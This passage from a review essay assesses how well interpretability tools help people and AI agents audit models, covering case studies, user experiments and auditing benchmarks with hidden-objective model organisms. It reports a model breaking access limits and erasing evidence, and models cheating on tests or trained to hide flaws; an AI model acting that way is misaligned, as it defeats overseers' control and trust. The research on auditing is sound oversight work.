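Even then, the effect may be unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a rhyming couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to plan the word "rabbit" before starting the second line. They changed the tool's description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

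A case study can't show how often a tool helps, because that requires a record of failed attempts. It also can't show whether the researchers would have reached the same finding without the tool. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) often found causes of unexpected behaviour just by editing prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After their AI agent renamed the function's "max" and "min" parameters to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. An AI predictor given natural language autoencoders, SAEs or activation oracles predicted the effects of such edits no better than it did with the transcript alone.

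Third, these tests don't show that other people could do the same. Lindsey and colleagues say their interface for exploring attribution graphs takes time to master. Outsiders can also have trouble repeating an experiment. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones, because its instructions indicated a reward for even numbers. Steering the model with an edited description, in which even numbers earned a penalty, made odd answers more common. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently does not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

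Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run a controlled comparison as well, but the auditors in it were AI agents.

### Four successes out of how many?

Suppose two teams each publish four successful case studies. One team tried its tool on 5 problems and the other on 40. If neither reports its failures, readers see the same thing from both teams, although the results mean something very different:

| Attempts | Successes | Observed success rate | 95% confidence interval |
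|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 3% to 24% |

The intervals are wide because the samples are small, but they do not overlap. An auditor with a week to examine a model would have good reason to learn the first tool and might reasonably skip the second.

Selection can also make a worthless tool look good. Imagine that each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of producing a convincing but false story. In 40 attempts, researchers should expect four such stories, and the probability of getting at least one is

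$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 0.985$$

Researchers can cherry-pick examples without being dishonest, because they naturally write up the ones they understood, and a paper full of inconclusive ones would be tedious to read. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists cherry-picking among the field's common pitfalls, citing an earlier critique by Stephen Casper. It recommends testing on random or complete sets of examples and reporting the negative results.

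Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about their failures. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found signs that the model planned its rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. They describe their examples as "existence proofs" and as a biased sample.

That estimate is useful but rough. The researchers themselves decided what counted as satisfying, and they say the rate is hard to quantify precisely. It also comes from experts working on prompts they chose, so it is probably a poor guide to how newcomers would do on assigned problems. Because it is only a success rate, it doesn't measure uplift.

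Most additions to the published record of natural language autoencoder audits have been successes. Bazzani and Mossing write that such tools are now commonly used in audits before a model's release, and they give two further examples. In one, researchers found that Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned. In the other, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke through limits on its access to a system and then removed the evidence, which the tool described as an attempt to avoid detection. Regular use suggests that Anthropic's staff find the tool worth their time. But without a count of the audits in which it produced nothing or misled someone, readers can learn little from additional successes about how often it helps.

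### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be wrong. Yet the paper cites studies in which several methods produced plausible explanations of such networks. Saliency maps can look convincing even after researchers randomise a model's weights. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, and some causal methods have the same problem.

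The paper's own experiments use probes. In one, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model. They did the same with $B = 100$ copies of BERT that had fresh random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the accuracy on the trained model and $T_b$ is the accuracy on random copy $b$, the test computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

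A small $p$ means that few random copies did as well as the trained model. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random copies. This is probably because a random network jumbles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect a word like "terrible". The probes could detect sentiment, but this was not evidence that BERT had learned to represent it. Some findings passed this kind of test. For example, the final layers of another trained model encoded the locations of places better than random versions did.

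Builders often judge a tool by whether its output makes sense. The dead salmon problem is that output can also make sense when there is nothing to find, so this impression is weak evidence that the tool works. Builders may be especially easy to convince because they know what they hope to see and can try another layer or token when the first shows nothing. They could test their judgement by trying to tell which unlabelled outputs come from trained networks and which come from random ones.

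Natural language autoencoders, which the probe experiments do not cover, also produce descriptions that sound right. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. In a rerun of the method, for instance, the tool gave a singer several invented "real names", although the text stated the correct one. The figures may overstate the problem, since a true claim about what the model expects next could count as unsupported. The descriptions also contained plenty of real information, as a language model using them alone could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

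Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for general themes and claims that recur across several tokens. They found that both were more likely to be true, but they could check this only for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model was thinking. Users must therefore decide which statements to believe, and someone who already has a theory can easily choose the ones that fit it. The count of languages in the five transcripts was a good safeguard against this because it included every mention.

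The dead salmon paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their tool this way and confirming what it suggests with other methods. An invented detail then wastes the auditor's time but need not lead to a false conclusion. Only a comparison can show whether the good leads are worth the time spent on bad ones.

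### When a case study is strong evidence

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend the case study as a scientific method. They argue that interpretability is too young for researchers to know which numbers to measure, and that a precise measurement of the wrong thing can mislead. They use the term "signal of structure" for observations so intricate that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced them. For example, the cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope were real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

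This answers the charge of cherry-picking well when the claim is that something exists, but less well when the structure could have come from somewhere else. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which can look striking mainly because they copy the outlines of the original image. They also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

Lindsey and colleagues make a related argument, that discoveries are the best measure of a method's value, as they were for the microscope. That is reasonable if the goal is to understand models, but the comparison supports a narrower conclusion about oversight. Hooke's drawings are excellent evidence that cells exist, but they don't show that doctors make better diagnoses with a microscope than without one.

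Causal checks better support claims about mechanisms. In the Dallas example, the researchers predicted a specific change, and "Sacramento" would be a strange answer if the features had nothing to do with states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts such interventions with the reconstruction test behind natural language autoencoders. A description can pass that test even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training kept improving reconstruction while the tool became worse at revealing some kinds of information, such as the period when a book was written.

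Successful interventions can still support more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network in which two parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input $X$, which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either part is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

A researcher who switches off $B$ finds that $A$ alone reproduces the output perfectly and concludes that $A$ is the mechanism. A colleague who switches off $A$ reaches the same conclusion about $B$. They could settle the matter with further interventions, such as setting each part to 0 or 1 while leaving the other alone, but only if they thought to try them.

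Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later found that each was partly right, and that their results could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

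## What experiments with human users have found

Some researchers have tested interpretability tools with human users, including online volunteers, doctors and chess grandmasters. Most participants liked the tools or said they were helpful, but clear gains in measured performance were less common. When participants did improve, the experiment often lacked the comparison needed to show that the tool was the cause.

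### Pictures of what a vision model detects

An early experiment tested feature visualisation, a widely used way of explaining image models. A computer generates a picture that activates one part of the network as strongly as possible, and a researcher studies the picture to work out what that part detects. Chris Olah and colleagues published a popular version of the method in 2017.

Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic feature visualizations with a much simpler aid, ordinary photographs that also strongly activate the same part of the network. Participants used one or the other to predict the network's activations. They were right 82% of the time with the synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with the photographs.

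The photographs also worked better than the synthetic pictures when participants saw only one example image, which cut accuracy with the synthetic pictures to 65%. The advantage held in most layers of the network and for both experts and lay people. It also held whether the researchers chose the visualisations by hand or at random, so cherry-picking can't explain it.

This controlled user study measured task performance, and its verdict on feature visualisation depends on the comparison. Participants did better with feature visualisations than they would have by guessing, but worse than with photographs that anyone could pull from a dataset. The task was also narrow. Someone who can predict when one part of a network will be active may still not know whether the network as a whole has a dangerous flaw.

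Browsers for SAE features now offer the same simple aid by showing users real texts that strongly activate a feature. More recent experiments have mostly studied language models and tools that let people do more than look at examples.

### Teaching newcomers with PatchLens

Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens, the browser tool for non-experts, on participants recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that shows the parts of a small language model, GPT-2, as it processes a sentence. After exclusions, the PatchLens group had 32 people and the Transformer Explainer group had 29.

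Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, such as whether a model writes one token at a time and whether a confident answer is necessarily correct. Guessing would have given about three correct answers. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66, a difference of −1.22 (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34).

That result is inconclusive because the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 2.20 questions. Transformer Explainer may have taught people considerably more than PatchLens, or the two tools may have been about equally good. The data rule out a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question.

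The size of the gap also depends on debatable choices. One question used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial does not. Without that question, the difference shrinks to 0.91 of 12 questions. The researchers also excluded six participants, four of whom had changed their answers about their AI background until they qualified. With those six included, the difference would have been 0.54 of 13 questions. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI at the start. Still, it scored higher in every version of the analysis.

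The comparison tool was a strong baseline. In an earlier evaluation that Lincroft and colleagues cite, its users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had used blog posts or videos. But in Lincroft and colleagues' own experiment, both groups had a tool and nobody took the test beforehand, so the results can't show how much either tool taught.

Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. One participant claimed to have told the model their mother's name the day before and asked for it, to see whether the model could draw on anything outside the prompt. That so many PatchLens users wrote their own prompts is encouraging for oversight, because auditors have to invent their own tests.

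It is less clear that seeing the model's internals caused the difference. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with one already loaded. The PatchLens tutorial also suggested at each step that people try their own prompt. Lincroft and colleagues noticed that participants mostly reused the tutorial's types of question with new content, so a similar tutorial might have led Transformer Explainer users to experiment too.

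PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 versus 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. They complained more often about the controls, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark for acceptable usability.

The experiment measured both usability and task performance, but the task was a general quiz that did not require anyone to predict what a particular model would do or find out what was wrong with it. People in the PatchLens group may not have realised how little they knew. They answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% in the other group, but rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. The difference in ratings could easily be due to chance.

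The earlier workshop for 13 philosophy students had no comparison group and no scored task, so it was closer to a usability test. Some students said they trusted the logit lens because of the people running the session, not because of anything they had seen in the tool. Students' confidence that they could explain how language models work rose in some cases and fell in others, and those whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues think these students had become more realistic, which is plausible, but there was no test to confirm it.

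Even accurate knowledge of how models work may not improve decisions. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which people received a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails. After the lesson, the participants accepted incorrect recommendations as often as before and ignored correct ones more often.

### More trust without better predictions

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested whether information from a model's activations helps people design a chatbot. The researchers asked 80 Prolific participants to write a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for an emotional support companion. They randomly assigned 42 participants to see a chart of the personality their prompt would probably produce. The others got the same chatbot without the chart.

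To make the chart, the researchers took differences between average activations, as in steering. For empathy, they compared the model's answers when told to be compassionate with its answers when told to be detached, which gave them a direction $b$. If $a$ is the activation at the last token of a participant's prompt, the prompt's empathy score before rescaling is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|}$$

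A high score means the activation points strongly towards the compassionate end. The team calculated eight such scores, each with two named ends, such as "sycophantic" and "honest", so the chart covered 16 traits.

Before anyone saw a chart, all participants guessed how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Toxicity never appeared in the scores, which left 15 traits to analyse. For 11 of these, the average guess differed significantly from the average score. Participants expected their chatbots to be more honest, encouraging and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious.

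Karny and colleagues conclude that users can't reliably anticipate how their chatbots will behave and need tools like theirs. But they compared users' guesses with activations, not with the chatbots' behavior. They had checked the activation scores on prompts written to express a trait at five levels. The level explained at least 73% of the variation in scores for empathy and four other traits, but only 56% or 57% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. So a participant whose guess about honesty disagreed with the chart may have been right.

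The rating scale is also a problem. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to match the scores. A full score meant that a prompt activated the trait as strongly as the most extreme prompts the researchers had generated for calibration. Participants could not know this, so someone who understood how the chatbot would behave could still pick the wrong number. Guesses and scores were positively correlated for all 15 traits, which suggests that participants knew roughly which prompts would produce more of a trait.

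The randomised comparison, which tests the chart itself, found little effect on what people did. People with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those without it. The two groups exchanged similar numbers of messages with their chatbots, and the final chatbots had similar personality scores. People with the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Participants were not asked for a second round of guesses, so the experiment could not show whether the chart made anyone's predictions more accurate.

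Participants still rated it highly, giving it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. They also trusted the chatbot more than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, $p = 0.042$).

Karny and colleagues report that the chart increased trust, a stronger claim than their data support. The group with the chart was already slightly, though not significantly, more trusting before seeing it, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups ($p = 0.437$). Trust at the end was also the only one of ten questionnaire measures on which the groups differed significantly. If the chart had no effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. The tests were not fully independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the trust result needs repeating before anyone relies on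 it.

If the effect is real, it should worry people who want to use such tools for oversight, because a tool that raises trust without improving prediction makes oversight worse by giving people a reason to check less. For example, a company might have 100 custom chatbots, ten of which have a serious flaw, and a reviewer who would recognise a flaw on inspection but can't tell in advance where to look. If she inspects 50 of them at random, she will miss five flawed ones on average. If a chart reassures her and she inspects only 20, she will miss eight on average, unless the chart also helps her choose the right 20.

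One participant's experience shows how the chart could help. They had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot was not prioritising it, and then received false information. This is a single anecdote, but an experiment could test whether the chart helps on a larger scale by giving people prompts with known bad effects and asking them to find the problem. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task of designing a supportive companion may have been too easy for the chart to matter.

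### Correcting a model's concepts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with doctors and card players. Both used concept bottleneck models, which researchers design to be understandable. Such a model first estimates to what extent each of a list of human-defined concepts is present, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. For a photograph of skin, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". A user who disagrees with an estimate can change it with a slider and see whether the prediction changes. Most mechanistic interpretability research instead examines models that were not designed to be understood, but the slider does change an internal step of the model's computation.

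Earlier work had shown that these models become more accurate when a computer replaces their mistaken concepts with the correct ones. Furby and colleagues wanted to know whether the same happens when people make the corrections.

In one experiment, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, each diagnosed skin conditions in ten images, with a model as a second opinion. The model was correct on 70% of the images. All the participants could see and change the model's concepts, and some also saw saliency maps highlighting the relevant parts of the image. Those with the maps were right 81.7% of the time and those without them 75.0%, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

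The experiment measured how well doctors did on a task much like their own work. Every doctor had both the model's advice and its concepts, so the results compare two versions of the explanations and can't show whether doctors do better with explanations than without them.

Seven of the 12 doctors changed at least one concept. When participants changed a concept for an image, their diagnosis matched the model's original prediction 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% when they did not. Furby and colleagues point out that the lower figure is closer to the model's 70% accuracy and take this as evidence that changing concepts helped people trust the model by the right amount.

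There are two problems with this. First, the doctors decided when to change a concept, and they probably did so more often when they already disagreed with the model. Second, a doctor can agree with the model at the right rate but on the wrong cases. If the model diagnosed seven of ten images correctly, a doctor who accepted its three mistakes and rejected three of its correct diagnoses would agree with it 70% of the time but be right about only four images.

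The other experiment had a better comparison. The researchers divided 104 people, mostly university staff and students, into eight groups to play blackjack with a model's advice. Four groups had an accurate model and four had one that made more mistakes. In each set of four, one group saw only the recommended move, another also saw the concepts (such as the total value of the player's cards), and the other two could also change them. The researchers scored each move against a standard strategy guide.

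| Model | Correct moves with advice only | Correct moves with advice and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts raised accuracy by about six percentage points with the better model and three with the worse one. Across both models combined, the improvement was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.042$, one-sided). This is one of the few measured benefits of showing people a model's intermediate steps.

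On its own test data, the accurate model chose the right move 98.9% of the time, so players could probably have beaten 91% by copying it. Much of the concepts' benefit may have come from persuading people to follow good advice, and people who saw concepts did agree with the models more often. That is useful when the advice is good, but an auditor needs a tool that also makes her less likely to follow bad advice.

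Being able to change the concepts brought no further significant improvement. Of the 52 players who had this option, 23 used it. With the less accurate model, their changes usually made the concept estimates more correct and the model's recommendation no worse, but with the accurate model, the recommendations got worse. Some players were probably experimenting with the sliders. Furby and colleagues also suspect that people and the models gave different weight to the same concepts, so a change that seemed sensible to a player did not have the expected effect. The automated test could not have revealed this, because its corrections came from a program that used the right values, not from people with their own ideas about how the game works.

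### Steering a draft with sliders

DimSteer, a writing tool by Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, also gives users sliders, but these act on the activations of an ordinary language model. For each writing task, the program generates 30 versions of the text and averages the activations in one layer for each version. It then finds up to three directions in which the versions vary most. A second model names the directions, with labels such as "Formality" or "Urgency". When the user moves the sliders, the program changes the activation $h$ at each new token to

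$$h' = h + \|h\| \sum_k \alpha_k \hat{v}_k$$

where $\hat{v}_k$ is the direction for slider $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is the slider's position, from −1.5 to 1.5. At zero, a slider does nothing.

Sixteen people who regularly used AI for writing revised five drafts with the sliders and five by typing instructions to the same model. Half used the sliders first, so practice should not have favoured either method. All 16 reported less mental demand and frustration with the sliders. The median effort rating was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 6 with typed instructions, and the average time per draft was 3.22 minutes with the sliders and 5.72 with typed instructions.

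These differences are large for a small experiment, but they are better evidence of convenience than of the quality of the texts. Participants decided when their own drafts were finished, and no independent reader judged them. Participants rated their success about equally with both methods, and eight of the 16 would rather type instructions for their own writing. Of the four kinds of human study, this is mainly a study of preferences and usability, with time taken as a measure of performance.

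The comparison also changed both the interface and the method of steering the model. The sliders steered activations, but people may simply find it easier to drag a control than to describe what they want. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They could do so by giving another group identical sliders that rewrite the instructions instead of steering activations.

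Some evidence suggests that the directions found in the activations were useful in their own right. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them. In a follow-up, eight other people compared sets of slider names taken from the activations with sets suggested by a chatbot. They preferred the sets from the activations in 21 of 32 comparisons, although they never used the sliders.

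Participants were less sure that each slider changed only what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. Side effects matter little in writing, because the writer can read the new draft and undo the change. They may be harder to notice when someone steers a model to make it safer, since they could appear in situations that nobody thought to test.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing and is much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers looked inside it for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

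They started with positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to others. For each, they searched for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates the chosen line from the inferior ones, by requiring that

$$v \cdot z^+_t \ge v \cdot z^-_t$$

at every step $t$, where $z^+_t$ and $z^-_t$ are the activations along the better and the worse line. For ideas that consist of avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Each direction is a candidate concept. The researchers kept a candidate only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of them. They also dropped concepts that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's own.

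The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles illustrating three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages and puzzle totals imply these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
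| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is impressive for players at this level after studying so few examples, but one of the four solved only one more puzzle than before.

The experiment in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* had no human control group. It compared players' performance before and after a lesson, so any improvement may not have come from the tool. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the paper acknowledges that difficulty varied. The players may also have got used to AlphaZero's style, which would help them match its moves even if they hadn't learned a particular concept.

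The researchers did use a control when they taught the concepts to the weaker version of AlphaZero. It improved much more after training on examples of a concept than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The random positions also helped a little, so the study with grandmasters needed the same control. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's analysis of random positions and then solved the same final puzzles. Any advantage for the grandmasters who studied the concepts would then be due to the concepts.

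The players' comments suggest that they learned something specific. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's position and allowed a later queen sacrifice. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the analysis. The same player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it. With another concept, a player found the right move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a similar one afterwards.

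Researchers used an interpretability tool to select the lessons, and the grandmasters saw only chess positions and moves. This may be a practical way to involve experts who know their subject but not neural networks. It works in chess partly because a grandmaster can follow AlphaZero's analysis and see why a move is good. An auditor can't always check a model's behaviour in this way, particularly if the model is hiding something.

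### Expert users and oversight tasks

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) is another user study, and its users were interpretability researchers. It presents SAEfarer, an SAE browser for models that sort texts into categories. SAEfarer can rank features by the mistakes the model makes when they are active, so a user can look for features that are often active when the model labels a technology article as business news.

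After a tutorial and some practice, five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability spent 30 minutes using the browser to explore a model that classifies news articles. The researchers then interviewed them. The students generally liked the browser and found the rankings helpful, but they wanted to read whole articles, not just the few words around an active token. Without the full text, they could not always tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article was mislabelled in the dataset. Some also doubted the quality of the SAE because they could not interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour with new text.

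Kerrigan and colleagues describe this usability test as a pilot. It revealed problems that would have spoiled a larger experiment. But the students weren't given a particular fault to look for, nobody scored their conclusions, and no comparison group examined the same model without the browser.

The table sets out who took part in each study, what the researchers compared the tool with, and what they measured:

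| Study | Users | Comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski | Experts and lay people | Photographs | Predictions of activations |
| Lincroft and colleagues | Newcomers to AI | Another teaching tool | Quiz answers |
| Karny and colleagues | Online volunteers | Same chatbot, no chart | Design behaviour, trust |
| Furby and colleagues, skin images | Dermatology experts | Two versions of the explanations | Diagnoses |
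| Furby and colleagues, blackjack | Lay people | Advice without explanations | Moves |
| Mallavarapu and Gu | Regular users of AI writing tools | Typed instructions | Effort, time |
| *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* | Chess grandmasters | None | Match with AlphaZero's moves |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | Interpretability PhD students | None | Interview comments |

None of these studies measured whether an internals-based tool helps experts find a model's hidden flaws. The dermatologists' task was the closest to oversight, because they had to notice when the model's diagnosis was wrong, and they had the relevant expertise. The PhD students were probably the most similar to a laboratory's own auditors, and they used the kind of tool those auditors might use.

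## AI agents as stand-ins for human users

Several experiments have measured whether tools based on a model's internals help auditors find hidden flaws, but the auditors were AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop so that it can call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next.

In *AuditBench*, the benchmark with 56 model organisms, the agent is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model it is auditing and, in most runs, use one extra tool. The software prompts it to continue until it has written 25,000 tokens, then prompts it for its ten guesses. The researchers then repeat the process with a different tool or none.

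The experiment ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits. At an hour per audit, a person working full-time would need almost six years to do them all. In an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams of people audited a model with a hidden objective, and three found the objective. Bricken and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents, which, unlike the human teams, could audit it again with other tools.

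Using the same agent for every run removes noise from differences between users, but it also prevents a study from measuring those differences. Sixteen runs by Haiku 4.5 are like 16 attempts by one person who remembers none of the earlier ones, so they provide little evidence of how a tool's benefit would vary across a team of auditors.

### Black-box tools did best in AuditBench

The three most successful tools in *AuditBench* were all black-box tools, and one internals-based tool made the agent considerably worse:

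| Extra tool | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model continues a reply that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

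For the black-box tools in the table, an auxiliary model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, the same three techniques had success rates of about 35%, no better than chat.

Results for internals-based tools depended on how the researchers had trained the audited models. On models trained on documents, with the weaker of two kinds of training against disclosure, the five internals-based tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On similar models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that training methods strongly affect how interpretable model organisms are. A laboratory that tested a tool on only one kind of model organism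 could therefore easily reach the wrong conclusion about it.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to three of the internals-based tools. SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles returned results only for 50 fixed, generic prompts, which the agent could not change. The best black-box tools let the agent give the auxiliary model a hint about what to try. The experiment is good evidence about the tools as built, but weaker evidence that looking inside a model is less useful than prompting it.

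Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They put a tool's output into a single prompt and asked a language model for ten guesses. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, a difference the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap".

One cause was that the agent sometimes ignored a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of text completion, the agent never called it. Tools could also mislead the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real one. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features about competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic coding questions.

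An experienced human auditor could have recognised the programming clue, but might also have believed the false confessions. The size of the gap therefore depends on the user as well as the tool, so the result for Haiku 4.5 may not apply to people or even to newer agents.

### Controlling for what models reveal when asked

An auditor with an internals-based tool may succeed simply because the model explains itself when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) controlled for this by training models that differ in how truthfully they explain themselves.

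The study trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to state their real rule, a third learned to state a false one, and the rest learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second model then used that guess to predict 90 more decisions.

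| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when the model answered truthfully, and made predictions slightly worse when it did not. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision, helped in all three cases. SAEs and the logit lens did not. Zhong and colleagues found that the outputs of these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, or other things unrelated to the rule, rather than which facts the model had used.

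They also proved a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new case $X$, $D$ the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. Adding $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information, in nats, that $W$ provides about $Y$ to someone who already has everything else. If that is 0.02 nats, the limit is ten percentage points. If it is zero, the tool can't help at all.

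This limit applies to an ideal auditor who draws every conclusion the evidence allows. A real auditor could still benefit from a tool that only presents existing information more clearly. In the experiment, a simple program with no access to the models' internals searched for rules that fitted the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them. On models with false explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as the agent with relevance patching. The program knew what form the rules took, which gave it an advantage, but its score suggests that part of the tool's uplift may have come from making up for the agent's poor use of the examples.

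Agents also make it cheap to search for improvements to a method. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent try 78 variations in about 25 hours for around $600. The best one was only one or two percentage points more accurate than relevance patching, a difference mostly within the margin of error.

The models in this experiment were small, and their rules used clearly labelled facts. The researchers argue that tools that fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This argument is reasonable for tools meant to identify which inputs drive a decision, but less convincing for SAEs, which auditors may use to notice a topic they had not thought of.

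### Behaviours that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues used their prompt-editing experiments to test tools on behaviours that researchers had not planted. An agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had to judge from the original conversation whether an edit would greatly change how often the behaviour occurred. It could also query one internals-based tool up to five times.

The score was the probability that the agent would rank a randomly chosen true claim about an edit above a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, access to a tool changed the score by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Results were similar for agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to find better prompts and settings.

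The tools affected the agent's answers, but the improvements and new mistakes roughly cancelled out. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, natural language autoencoders explicitly described a cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

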